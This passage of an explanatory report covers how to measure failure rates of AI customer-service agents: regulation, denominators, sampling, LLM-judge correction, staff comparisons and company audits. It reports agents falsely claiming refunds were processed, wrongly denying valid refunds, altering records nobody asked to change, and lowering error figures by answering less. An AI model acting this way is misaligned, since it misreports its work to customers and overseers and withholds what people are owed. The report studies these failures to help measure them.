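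The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in March to the five-minute version, which also capped total hold time at ten minutes. It argued in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that demand for customer service rises and falls, companies use chatbots partly to absorb the peaks, and a rigid deadline would force them to hire more staff instead. The final act addresses much of this objection by allowing 15 minutes, an appointment as an alternative, and a good-faith defence.

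The foundation's second objection was that the attorney general would have to prove repeated violations from consumer complaints alone, because the bill did not require companies to record response times. The final act does not address this objection. The foundation may have overstated the difficulty, since prosecutors could seek any logs a company keeps for its own purposes. But a company that keeps poor logs is harder to pursue, and the good-faith test gives prosecutors one more thing to prove. The final act also drops the March version's requirement that companies maintain a complaint process for customers who could not reach a person.

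The Reason Foundation proposed an alternative standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine. This is closer to what customers care about, but it would be harder to enforce. A timestamp can show whether someone waited 15 minutes, but judging whether a company resolved a refund dispute correctly requires knowing what the correct outcome was. A legislature that adopted such a standard without requiring data would make the foundation's own enforcement problem worse.

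A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill. In an April letter, CalChamber (2026) argued that time limits would rush human staff, cause errors and stress, and compromise data security. It also objected that the bill would force online platforms to offer telephone support, even for free services. In May it added that the bill would impose significant operating and compliance costs. By June it was also criticizing undefined terms and a definition of "online customer service platform" that no longer served any purpose.

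Legislators accepted some of this. The final act does not require a company to start a telephone service if it had none on 1 January 2027, and its definition of services excludes those with a free option. It keeps the redundant definition, but omits the April version's exemption for situations in which time pressure might increase fraud or unauthorised access.

The worry about rushed staff is reasonable. InternetWorks, an association of online companies, made a similar argument in a statement quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, saying that deadlines push staff to value speed over solving the problem. A company could meet the 15-minute limit by having junior employees answer quickly, apologise and promise to look into it. Customers would then reach a person sooner, but repeat contacts would rise. Publishing both the time to reach a person and the number of repeat contacts would test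 the objection, but the act doesn't require companies to publish either.

### New York City's proposed rules

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules that go further on data. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that companies had "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds" (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026). The commentator Markus Brinsa describes the draft rules in detail in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026).

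The draft would require a business to disclose at the start of a conversation that the customer is dealing with an automated system. It would also make it a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that do not address their problem, or give them irrelevant or erroneous answers. Unlike California's act, the draft could therefore apply to a bad automated answer even when the customer never asks for a person. Scripted telephone menus also count as automated systems.

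Under the draft, a business whose automated system offers no route to human staff would be presumed to be in breach, though it could try to rebut the presumption. Businesses would be expected to let customers join a queue with an estimated wait in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent". If no staff are available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business may instead offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback with a stated timeframe.

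Those alternatives may suit some customers. Brinsa recounts a public comment from someone who spent more than four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's AI telephone system to leave information the pharmacy had asked for, and who said a voicemail inbox would have been enough. Such an inbox would be recorded as a failure if only live conversations counted as successes. But if every offer of a callback counted, the successes would include callbacks that customers never received.

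Businesses that broke the rules would owe restitution to the customers they harmed and pay fines ranging from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for repeat offenders. Under the draft, relying on a technology would not be a defence for violating any law or rule the department enforces.

The most useful part for measurement is a duty to compile certain figures at least once a year, including the number of automated interactions resolved without a transfer to human staff and the number involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa argues that the second figure acts as a check on the first, because a customer who returns the next day probably did not have the problem solved. The check is weaker for refunds, because a customer told on Monday that the money is on its way may not suspect a false success until the following week, after the 72 hours have passed. A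 seven-day window would catch more of these cases but would also include more contacts about new problems.

The draft also calls for logs of individual interactions. According to a summary on Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, these would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only entered a queue or received an alternative. A reviewer could then calculate the share of requests that succeed, which goes unrecorded under California's act. The logs would not show whether the employee then corrected the charge or returned the promised call. To find out, a reviewer would have to match each transfer to the customer's later contacts and the company's payment records.

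## How to turn a count of failures into a rate

Suppose a reviewer has matched an agent's conversations to the payment records and has an exact count of the refunds the agent wrongly refused. The reviewer can learn little from that count without dividing it by something, and the choice of divisor can change the resulting rate more than thirtyfold.

Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and customers ask for a refund in 40,000 of them. The company owes the refund in 30,000 of those cases, and the agent wrongly denies 900 of them. For simplicity, we assume that no conversation contains more than one request and that the agent never grants a refund the company does not owe. The agent therefore refuses 10,900 requests, 10,000 rightly and 900 wrongly.

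### Choosing the denominator

| Divide the 900 wrongful denials by | Rate | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations (1,000,000) | 0.09% | How much of the agent's total work ends in a wrongful denial? |
| Refund requests (40,000) | 2.25% | How often does a request for a refund end in a wrongful denial? |
| Valid claims (30,000) | 3% | If the company owes a customer a refund, how likely is the agent to refuse it? |
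| Refusals (10,900) | 8.3% | If the agent has refused a refund, how likely is the refusal to be wrong? |

All four figures are correct, but only the 3% is a failure rate in the strict sense, because the agent can wrongly deny a refund only when the customer is entitled to one. A regulator or customer should usually want that figure.

The 0.09% depends heavily on what else customers ask about. If a delivery problem brought in another million questions about late parcels, the rate would halve without any improvement in how the agent handles refunds. The company can still use it to plan for how many corrections to expect from a given volume of traffic. The 2.25% is easier to produce than the 3%, because the company can count requests without deciding which were valid, but it falls whenever more people make invalid requests. The 8.3% would help a company decide whether to have human staff check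 every refusal.

Another option is to divide failures by the number of actions the agent took. In their benchmark study, Yang and colleagues measured the share of executed consequential actions that were correct. An agent can score well on this measure by doing very little. When the researchers had the model GPT-OSS-20B hold back if it was unsure, the share of correct actions in the retail tasks rose from 83% to 89%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 38% to 14%. The measure also leaves out wrongful denials, because a refusal is not an executed action.

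The numerator and denominator also need the same unit. A customer who contacts the company three times about one cracked kettle, and is refused each time, has three failed conversations but one denied claim. Dividing failed conversations by claims would overstate the failure rate.

None of these rates distinguishes a small loss from a large one. Suppose 800 of the wrongful denials concern $20 items and 100 concern $600 items, for a total of $76,000. If all valid claims that month came to $1.5 million, the agent denied 3% of the claims but withheld 5.1% of the money. In general,

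weighted failure rate = Σ w_i f_i / Σ w_i,

where w_i is the weight given to claim i, and f_i is 1 if the agent wrongly denied it and 0 otherwise. Money is the easiest weight to use, but it leaves out a good deal. Losing $20 hurts some customers more than others, and a denial that human staff reverse the next day does less harm than one that stands. Any choice of weights involves a value judgement, so a company that publishes a weighted rate should publish the plain one too.

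### Sampling conversations

A real company would not know that there were 900 wrongful denials. It would have to find them by checking conversations, and a simple random sample is a poor way to find something this rare. A sample of 1,000 conversations would contain 0.9 wrongful denials on average, and about 40% of such samples would contain none.

Stratified sampling is usually better. The reviewers divide the conversations into groups (strata), draw a random sample from each, and combine the results according to the size of the groups:

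overall rate = Σ W_k p_k,

where W_k is the share of all conversations in group k and p_k is the failure rate in the sample from that group. Reviewers can then check a larger fraction of the groups where failures are likely without distorting the total. The selection within each group still has to be random. If reviewers pick the conversations that customers rated badly, they will find plenty of failures but won't be able to calculate a rate.

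Suppose the reviewers check 400 of the 10,900 refusals and find 33 that were wrong. That is 8.25%, which suggests about 900 wrongful denials in total. Another sample of 400 would probably give a slightly different number, and a confidence interval shows how much chance could matter. If reviewers drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For x failures in n checks, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, is

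[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 33 failures in 400 checks, this gives 5.9% to 11.4%. The company has therefore wrongly denied between about 650 and 1,240 refunds, or 2.2% to 4.1% of valid claims. With very small samples, the interval can be too wide to be much use. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that an automatic check on an ordering agent caught two of the nine recurring problems that human review had found, or 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%.

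These intervals assume the failures are independent, which they often aren't. One outdated document can produce fifty wrongful denials in an afternoon, and fifty failures with one cause provide much less information than fifty independent ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by recalculating its result 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random instead of individual pairs of review comments. A company could likewise draw whole days at random, or customers with all their conversations.

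### When the reviewers find nothing

The sample of refusals leaves out customers whom the agent talked out of applying. Suppose the reviewers also check 300 of the other 989,100 conversations and find no wrongful denials. If the true rate in this group is p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% limit here is 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

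In such a large group, 1% would be almost 9,900 wrongful denials, eleven times the number among the recorded refusals, so the clean sample offers little reassurance. The reviewers could do better by searching for words such as "refund" and "money back" and sampling from the matches. If 20,000 conversations matched, 300 clean checks would put the upper limit on wrongful denials among them at about 200, though the search would miss customers who used other words.

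Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, but also advises checking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Reviews of conversations need the same check, because a reviewer who cannot see the courier's records may pass 300 refusals that look sound but are not. The 1% is a ceiling, so the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using the ceiling as a drug's frequency figure can make a side effect that never occurred in trials look more common than it is. Even so, regulators' guidance recommends it over a frequency calculated from voluntary reports. Complaints about agents have a similar weakness to voluntary reports, because many failures never lead to a complaint.

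### How many conversations to check

Comparing two agents, or one agent before and after an update, takes larger samples than many people expect. Suppose one agent wrongly denies 2% of valid claims and another denies 4%. The number of claims to check for each agent is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 2% and 4%, the answer is about 1,140 conversations for each agent. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,820.

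Each of those conversations has to contain a valid claim. Only 3% of all conversations at the invented company do, so a reviewer sampling at random would need about 38,000 conversations per agent to find 1,140 with valid claims.

A company that checks too few conversations can easily report that an update made no significant difference. If it checked 200 valid claims from before the update and 200 from after, it would have only about a 22% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful denials from 2% to 4%. The confidence interval for the change is more informative than the result of the significance test, because it would show that a large increase was still possible.

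### Correcting the errors of an LLM judge

Because reading thousands of conversations is expensive, companies often use an LLM judge to label them. The judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound conversations that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is θ, the share of conversations it flags will be

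flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 6% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The estimated failure rate is (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or 3.9%. In 10,000 conversations, the judge would flag 312 of the about 390 real failures. It would also flag 288 of the 9,610 conversations without a failure, so almost half of its 600 flags would be false alarms.

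When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate is very sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 94% instead of 97%, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for the whole 6%.

Measuring specificity that precisely takes many human labels. The study of AI reviewers tested its judge on 164 pairs of comments, and the judge was right about 91 of the 94 pairs that should have been negative. Its specificity was therefore 96.8%, with a 95% interval of 91% to 99%. If the customer service judge had also been right about 91 of 94 sound conversations, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. That range doesn't account for uncertainty about sensitivity.

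*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. Every imperfect judge has one true failure rate at which its misses and false alarms cancel out. For the judge in this example, it is 13%. The flagged rate overstates failure when the true rate is below 13% and understates it when the true rate is above 13%, so two companies using the same judge could report figures that are wrong in opposite directions.

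The correction cannot help if the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues used generated conversations to test an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100, the automatic check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity, so people have to read conversations to learn the true rate.

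The judge in that system had often detected the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the pass/fail check ignored these notes and used only crashes and a few fixed rules. Testing the judge alone would have made the system look much better than it was, so a company has to measure the sensitivity of the whole process that produces its published number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test conversations contained an unusually large share of the problems this check handles worst.

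Human labels have errors too. When two people independently labelled 80 of these conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. (The overlap between two such lists can also help to estimate how many cases both missed.)

### Judges and false success

Judges seem to be especially poor at spotting false successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations from tau2-bench. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and 616 of those failures were false successes.

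Advani then asked five LLM judges to separate false successes from real ones and measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best combination of judge and instructions reached 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification barely helped. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages, which false successes contain. A simple program that had learned which words and phrases accompany false successes scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

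Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of conversations, the program found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the published figures imply that about 45% of the conversations in its test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the program's test. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations could find only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on this share, so they are stronger evidence that the program did better.

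The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be harder to fool. But a company that can check whether the refund tool ran has little reason to use an AI judge.

### Combining human labels with a judge's labels

Measuring a judge's sensitivity requires real failures that people found without the judge's help. At a failure rate of 3.9%, reviewers would have to read about 2,600 random conversations to find 100 failures. They could then estimate the failure rate from that sample alone. Whether the judge improves the estimate depends on how the company combines the judge's labels with the reviewers' labels.

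Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts with the human failure rate in the labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate by the difference between the judge's flagged rate across all conversations and its flagged rate in the labelled sample:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in sample).

The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It also shows that when labels are simply "failed" or "correct", no method of this general kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

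Their formulas give the following margins if the judge from the earlier example labels 100,000 conversations and people label another 2,600 drawn at random from the same traffic.

| Method | Estimate with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.9% ± 0.74 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.9% ± 0.94 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.9% ± 0.75 points |
| PPI++ | 3.9% ± 0.58 points |

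Here, only PPI++ does better than ignoring the judge and using only the hand labels. The original form of prediction-powered inference does no better, and the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse. Without the judge, reviewers would need to label about 4,200 conversations by hand to match the precision of PPI++.

Rare failures are hard to measure with these methods. Lee and colleagues found that a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction is most likely to be more precise than human labels alone when the rate is near 50%. When they tested seven judges on comparisons of chatbot answers, human labels alone were more precise than any of them, although one judge was more precise than human labels on an easier set of questions.

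The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the human labels are old. Suppose the failure rate doubles to 7.8% a few months after the company collected its labels, and the judge now flags 9% of conversations. The correction gives the right rate, 7.8%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 6.9%, and PPI++ gives 5.4%, because both assume that the labelled conversations resemble the current ones. But the correction is right only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. A new model may fail in ways that the judge misses more often, so fresh labels are safer after any major change.

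When labels are scarce, limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range can also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range suggested by the human labels. This can introduce some bias but makes the estimate more stable. In the paper's tests, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all conversations alike. A version that grouped conversations by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were few.

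### Comparing an agent with human staff

A failure rate of 3% may be worse or better than what customers had before, so companies like to compare their AI agents with human staff. The comparison is often unfair, because the AI agent handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to the staff.

Suppose the agent fails twice as often as human staff on both kinds of case:

| | Failure rate, easy cases | Failure rate, hard cases | Share of cases that are easy | Overall failure rate |
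|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2% | 20% | 95% | 2.9% |
| Human staff | 1% | 10% | 20% | 8.2% |

The agent looks almost three times as reliable even though it fails more often on every type of case. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Applying both sets of failure rates to the same mix of cases corrects it. If 80% of the company's cases are easy, the agent's standardised rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, and the rate for human staff is 2.8%.

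Standardising requires a definition of "hard" based on facts known before anyone handled the case, such as the type of request or the value of the item. Defining hard cases as those the agent transferred would be circular. Even a good definition will probably miss some of the difficulty, because customers who reach human staff after a bad conversation with the agent may be angrier and have more complicated problems than others in the same category.

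Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. The company would send a random 5% of new requests directly to human staff and compare their final outcomes with those of requests that began with the AI agent. Cases that the agent later transferred would still count in the agent's group. The comparison shows whether customers do better when the agent answers first.

An LLM judge can also bias the comparison. It might accept an agent's fluent replies too readily and mark down an employee's terse ones, so its error rates would differ between the two groups. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which one language model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another on a set of biology questions. One judge's raw labels made the better model look 13 points less accurate. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with a single set of error rates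 for both models, made it look 33 points less accurate, and the true difference was well outside the 95% interval. The judge was much worse at assessing one model's answers than the other's, and the correction magnified the resulting bias.

PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, estimating it at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each system compared, and making weaker claims when this number is low or differs between systems. A company comparing its AI agent with its staff would therefore need people to label a sample of conversations from each.

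### How often human staff get it wrong

Measured error rates for human staff vary widely. Some of the best figures come from tax authorities, which answer millions of calls and have outside auditors.

For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 test calls between February and May 2025 to ask general tax questions. Human staff gave accurate answers 17% of the time on individual taxes, 54% on business taxes and 56% on benefits. But the agency's own reviewers had scored more than 100,000 calls in the previous fiscal year and put accuracy at 94%, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's briefing for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025).

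Differences in the types of questions asked probably explain much of the gap. The agency told the committee that about 80% of its calls concern the caller's own tax file, but the auditors asked only general questions. In its opening statement, the agency applied the 94% accuracy figure to calls about personal files, although notes in the same briefing give it as the result for all the calls reviewed. If the opening statement is right and the audit results hold for the other 20% of calls, overall accuracy would be between 79% and 86%.

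The agency also objected that 167 calls was a small sample. The calls covered all three subjects, so the 17% is based on fewer than 167. If a third of the calls concerned individual taxes, the 95% interval would be about 9% to 29%, which is wide but far below 94%.

The auditors also tested the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (CFJC Today, 2025) describes as rule-based. Charlie answered two of six questions accurately, while other public AI tools answered five of six, a member of parliament noted in a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca. The intervals for these accuracy rates are 10% to 70% for Charlie and 44% to 97% for the other tools. Six questions are too few to show that Charlie was more accurate than the staff.

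The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) listened to 200 recorded calls to two tax lines. About a quarter of callers did not receive quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. If the recordings were a random sample, the 95% interval is about 19% to 31%. This rate applies only to the two lines, not to all of the more than 28 million calls that tax staff answered in fiscal year 2025, a total reported in TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026). It also includes failures other than wrong answers, because the quality standard covers courtesy and promptness.

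Staff with a narrower task can do much better. Accounting Today's *Progress, long lines and fisticuffs highlight TIGTA report* describes an earlier TIGTA review that found private tax debt collectors 97.8% accurate. An agent that gave wrong answers 10% of the time would be far more accurate than the Canadian staff who answered general questions, but less accurate than these debt collectors. A company that wants a fair benchmark has to measure its own staff on the same kinds of request, with reviewers who apply the same standard and, where possible, don't know whether a person or an agent wrote the reply.

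## What company records and company surveys show

A company already has most of the evidence it needs to compare its AI agent with its staff. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes, which is usually how much work the agent does. Companies rarely publish how often a deployed AI agent gets that work wrong.

### What the records can reveal

Each conversation leaves a transcript and a log of the agent's tool calls and their results. Payment records show whether any money moved, and contact records show whether the customer came back. If the customer appealed, human staff will have recorded a decision. A customer can also dispute the charge with their bank, which may take the payment back from the company (a chargeback). Companies often keep these records in separate systems, so someone has to match them by customer and order number.

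Suppose a shop with a 30-day refund rule matches its records for the kettle that the courier delivered late.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 5 May: the agent refuses a refund because 35 days have passed since delivery |
| Tool calls | The order system gave the agent a delivery date of 31 March |
| Courier's record | The courier delivered the kettle on 7 April |
| Repeat contacts | 7 May: the customer phones about the same order |
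| Appeal | 9 May: an employee approves the refund |
| Payment record | 12 May: the shop refunds the customer |

The refusal looks correct from the transcript and tool calls, but according to the courier's date, the customer made the request on day 28. Checking the courier's record for every refusal would be slow, so the shop can instead use the later entries to list every order on which the agent refused a refund and the customer got one anyway within, say, 60 days.

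Reviewers can start with that list, but it is not a count of wrongful denials. It can include correct refusals, because staff sometimes refund a customer as a goodwill gesture, and a company may let a chargeback stand when contesting it would cost more than the item. The list also omits everyone who accepted the refusal. If the agent wrongly denied 900 refunds and a fifth of those customers got their money by persisting, the list would contain only 180 of the wrongful denials. To estimate the rest, reviewers need a random sample of refusals and the full records for each.

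Matching records also exposes false successes. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes instructions for an LLM judge to flag any conversation in which the agent claims to have booked, sent or cancelled something without an earlier successful tool call. Payment records provide a stronger check because a payment can fail after the refund call succeeds. Banerjee recommends also looking for changes nobody requested, such as an agent refunding the right invoice but altering another customer's record.

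### An audit of real traffic

Liu and colleagues, who built the handling-contract test, published one of the few error rates based on exchanges with real customers. They obtained 1,000 exchanges, each with one customer message and one reply, from chatbots run by an unnamed "Company M". People recorded how many company policies applied to each exchange and whether the reply was wrong.

| Policies that applied | Exchanges | Errors | Error rate |
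|---|---|---|---|
| No clear policy | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Several | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 174 | 17.4% |

Exchanges involving several policies made up 48% of the sample and 79% of the errors. This supports the researchers' benchmark result that models make more errors when rules interact, but the gap is smaller. The error rate was about ten times as high on the benchmark's full questions as on its single-rule questions, while in the company's sample it was three times as high with several policies as with one. Most of the difference comes from the single-policy cases, where the error rate was 9.4% in real traffic and about 3% in the benchmark. The rate may be higher in real traffic because customers word their requests less clearly or because Company M uses weaker models. The benchmark's LLM judge also missed many errors.

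The 17.4% may not represent all of Company M's traffic, because Liu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the exchanges. If they chose them at random, the 95% interval is about 15% to 20%. If they favoured exchanges that involved company policies, 17.4% is too high. For example, if the error rate in each category is right but half of all traffic involves no clear policy, 40% involves one and 10% several, the overall error rate would be about 8%. Company M also excluded some exchanges that still contained sensitive details after redaction, and these may have included many about accounts and payments.

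The audit also measured errors per reply, not per conversation. If each reply had an independent 17.4% chance of being wrong, about 62% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would make the share lower. The audit therefore doesn't show what proportion of customers received a wrong answer.

The audit also cannot show how often the chatbots wrongly denied refunds. "Policy" here means any company rule about what a chatbot may, must or must not say, so the errors include both forbidden disclosures and needless refusals. The paper does not report how often the people labelling these exchanges agreed with each other, which matters because Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even strong annotators find replies governed by several policies hard to judge. They use the audit only to motivate their benchmark, and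 it is not strong enough evidence for much more.

### Other studies of live service

A field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, provides better evidence about what happens to customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats from August 2024. One of the researchers works for Alibaba. Halfway through the month, Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent, while the others continued to handle every chat themselves. The agent took only standard requests, which made up less than 10% of all chats.

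For those requests, chats became 16.8% shorter in the AI group relative to the control group. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues then grouped the agent's 11,069 chats by whether a supervisor took over and, if so, why. They compared each chat with a similar one handled entirely by human staff.

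| What happened | Share of chats | Chat length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

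These comparisons are less reliable than the experiment as a whole because chats were not randomly assigned to the rows. Customers who became frustrated probably had harder problems than average, which makes the agent look worse in that row than it was. Chats the agent finished alone were probably easier than average, so an unchanged rate of repeat contact could hide some failures.

Repeat contact did not rise, so Wang and colleagues suggest that customers rated those chats lower because of the agent's manner. But customers who gave up would also leave low ratings and not come back. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, and the researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, so the experiment does not measure a failure rate.

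In the experiment, the software tended to detect frustration late in the chat. Staff who took over at that point sent fewer messages, responded more slowly and did less to seek information or offer solutions than after other transfers. Late escalation may therefore give customers less help as well as slower help.

Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan, has published figures that look more like failure rates. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta trained its own model to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in customer service. Over five rounds of training, the model's share of "Bad Cases", meaning conversations with a confirmed failure, fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The share for GPT-5.4 was 4.60%.

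These percentages appear to come from simulated conversations, which Keeta generates and inspects for each new version. The new model's combined score of 96.07 is the average of its accuracy in the simulator (94.1%) and the share of conversations that were not Bad Cases (98.03%). In the live comparison, the new model's customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. That is encouraging for Keeta, but satisfied customers may still have received wrong answers.

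Keeta's inspection process could help other companies measure failures. It examines live conversations around the clock, checks each one against the policy in force at the time, and separates the model's mistakes from faults in the written procedures, the tools and the surrounding software. But an outside AI model does much of this work, so the results need the same checks as those of any other LLM judge.

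*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes another customer support project, whose developers have people review live conversations before accepting a new model. Their target is for fewer than 5% of the reviewed segments to contain a critical error in the advice given. This is not a measured rate, but it indicates how much serious error the developers would accept. They also warn that an agent can lower its rate of unsupported statements by answering fewer questions, asking for more clarification or transferring more customers, so they track how often it does each of these things.

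### Resolution, containment and deflection

Companies most often promote figures on conversations that human staff did not have to finish. Containment counts every conversation that ends without human staff, whether or not the problem was solved. A resolution rate is supposed to exclude unsolved problems, but the company chooses what counts as solved. Deflection is how many fewer contacts reach human staff than would have without the AI agent.

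Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and transfers 300 to human staff. Of the other 700 customers, 250 say their problem is solved and 450 leave without saying so. The agent solved the problem for 300 of those 450. The other 150 gave up or left with a wrong answer, and 60 of them return within seven days. Of the 250 who said their problem was solved, 20 were promised refunds that never arrived, and 10 of those 20 return within seven days.

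| Definition of success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation ended without human staff | 700 | 70% |
| It ended without human staff and the customer did not return within seven days | 630 | 63% |
| The customer said the problem was solved | 250 | 25% |
| The agent actually solved the problem | 530 | 53% |

Under the first definition, a customer who gives up counts as a success. Excluding customers who return within a week removes 70 of the failures but leaves 100 in the total. Counting only customers who confirm that the problem is solved leaves out 300 genuine successes but includes the 20 customers waiting for refunds that will not come. A company could report any of the first three figures as its resolution rate.

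The company can also raise the rate by leaving some customers out of the denominator. If 100 of the transferred customers asked for a person in their first message, the company could argue that the agent never had a chance to help them. Excluding them would raise the rate from 70% to 78%.

Deflection is harder to measure because nobody can observe how many people would have contacted human staff without the agent. Suppose 800 would have, and staff now receive 300 of those contacts. The agent has then deflected 500 contacts, even though it contained 700 conversations, because the other 200 came from customers who would not have contacted a person. A company that multiplies its contained conversations by the cost of a staff conversation would overstate its savings by 40%.

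The agent's supplier and the company that uses it both benefit from a generous definition of a resolved conversation. A supplier paid for each resolved conversation earns more if a conversation counts as resolved when the customer stops replying, and the company can report greater savings to investors.

Rates from different companies are hard to compare because they may be shares of different groups of chats. On Taobao, the agent finished 35% of the chats it handled without a supervisor taking over. Standard requests made up only 5.8% of the chats in the study, so finishing 35% of them would amount to roughly 2% of all chats. The 35% is therefore not comparable with another company's share of all customer inquiries.

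### Why false successes look like resolutions

A customer who believes that a refund is on its way will usually leave satisfied, and the company will count the conversation as resolved. Advani also measured how common such errors are among the failures in the 9,876 tau2-bench runs. False successes accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. (Another passage in the paper gives the range for airline and retail as 44% to 52%.)

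These are shares of failures, so they would rise if an agent made fewer other errors but had the same number of false successes. False successes occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail runs and 0.4% of all telecom runs.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer operates the phone and can see whether the repair worked. This may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But Advani does not claim that it caused the difference, because telecom was the only domain of this kind and had just 15 false successes. A company could test the idea in a live service by having its payment system send customers a separate confirmation of each refund, then checking whether false successes become less common or customers report them sooner.

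Advani identified false successes with a program that searched the closing messages of failed runs for claims such as "has been processed". This method could mislabel a run in which the agent issued the refund it promised but failed another part of the task. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with about 92% of them, so the labels seem reasonably sound. The program could not classify about a fifth of all failures, some of which may also have been false successes.

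The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, but in the false successes it tended to write why an action should have worked without checking that it had.

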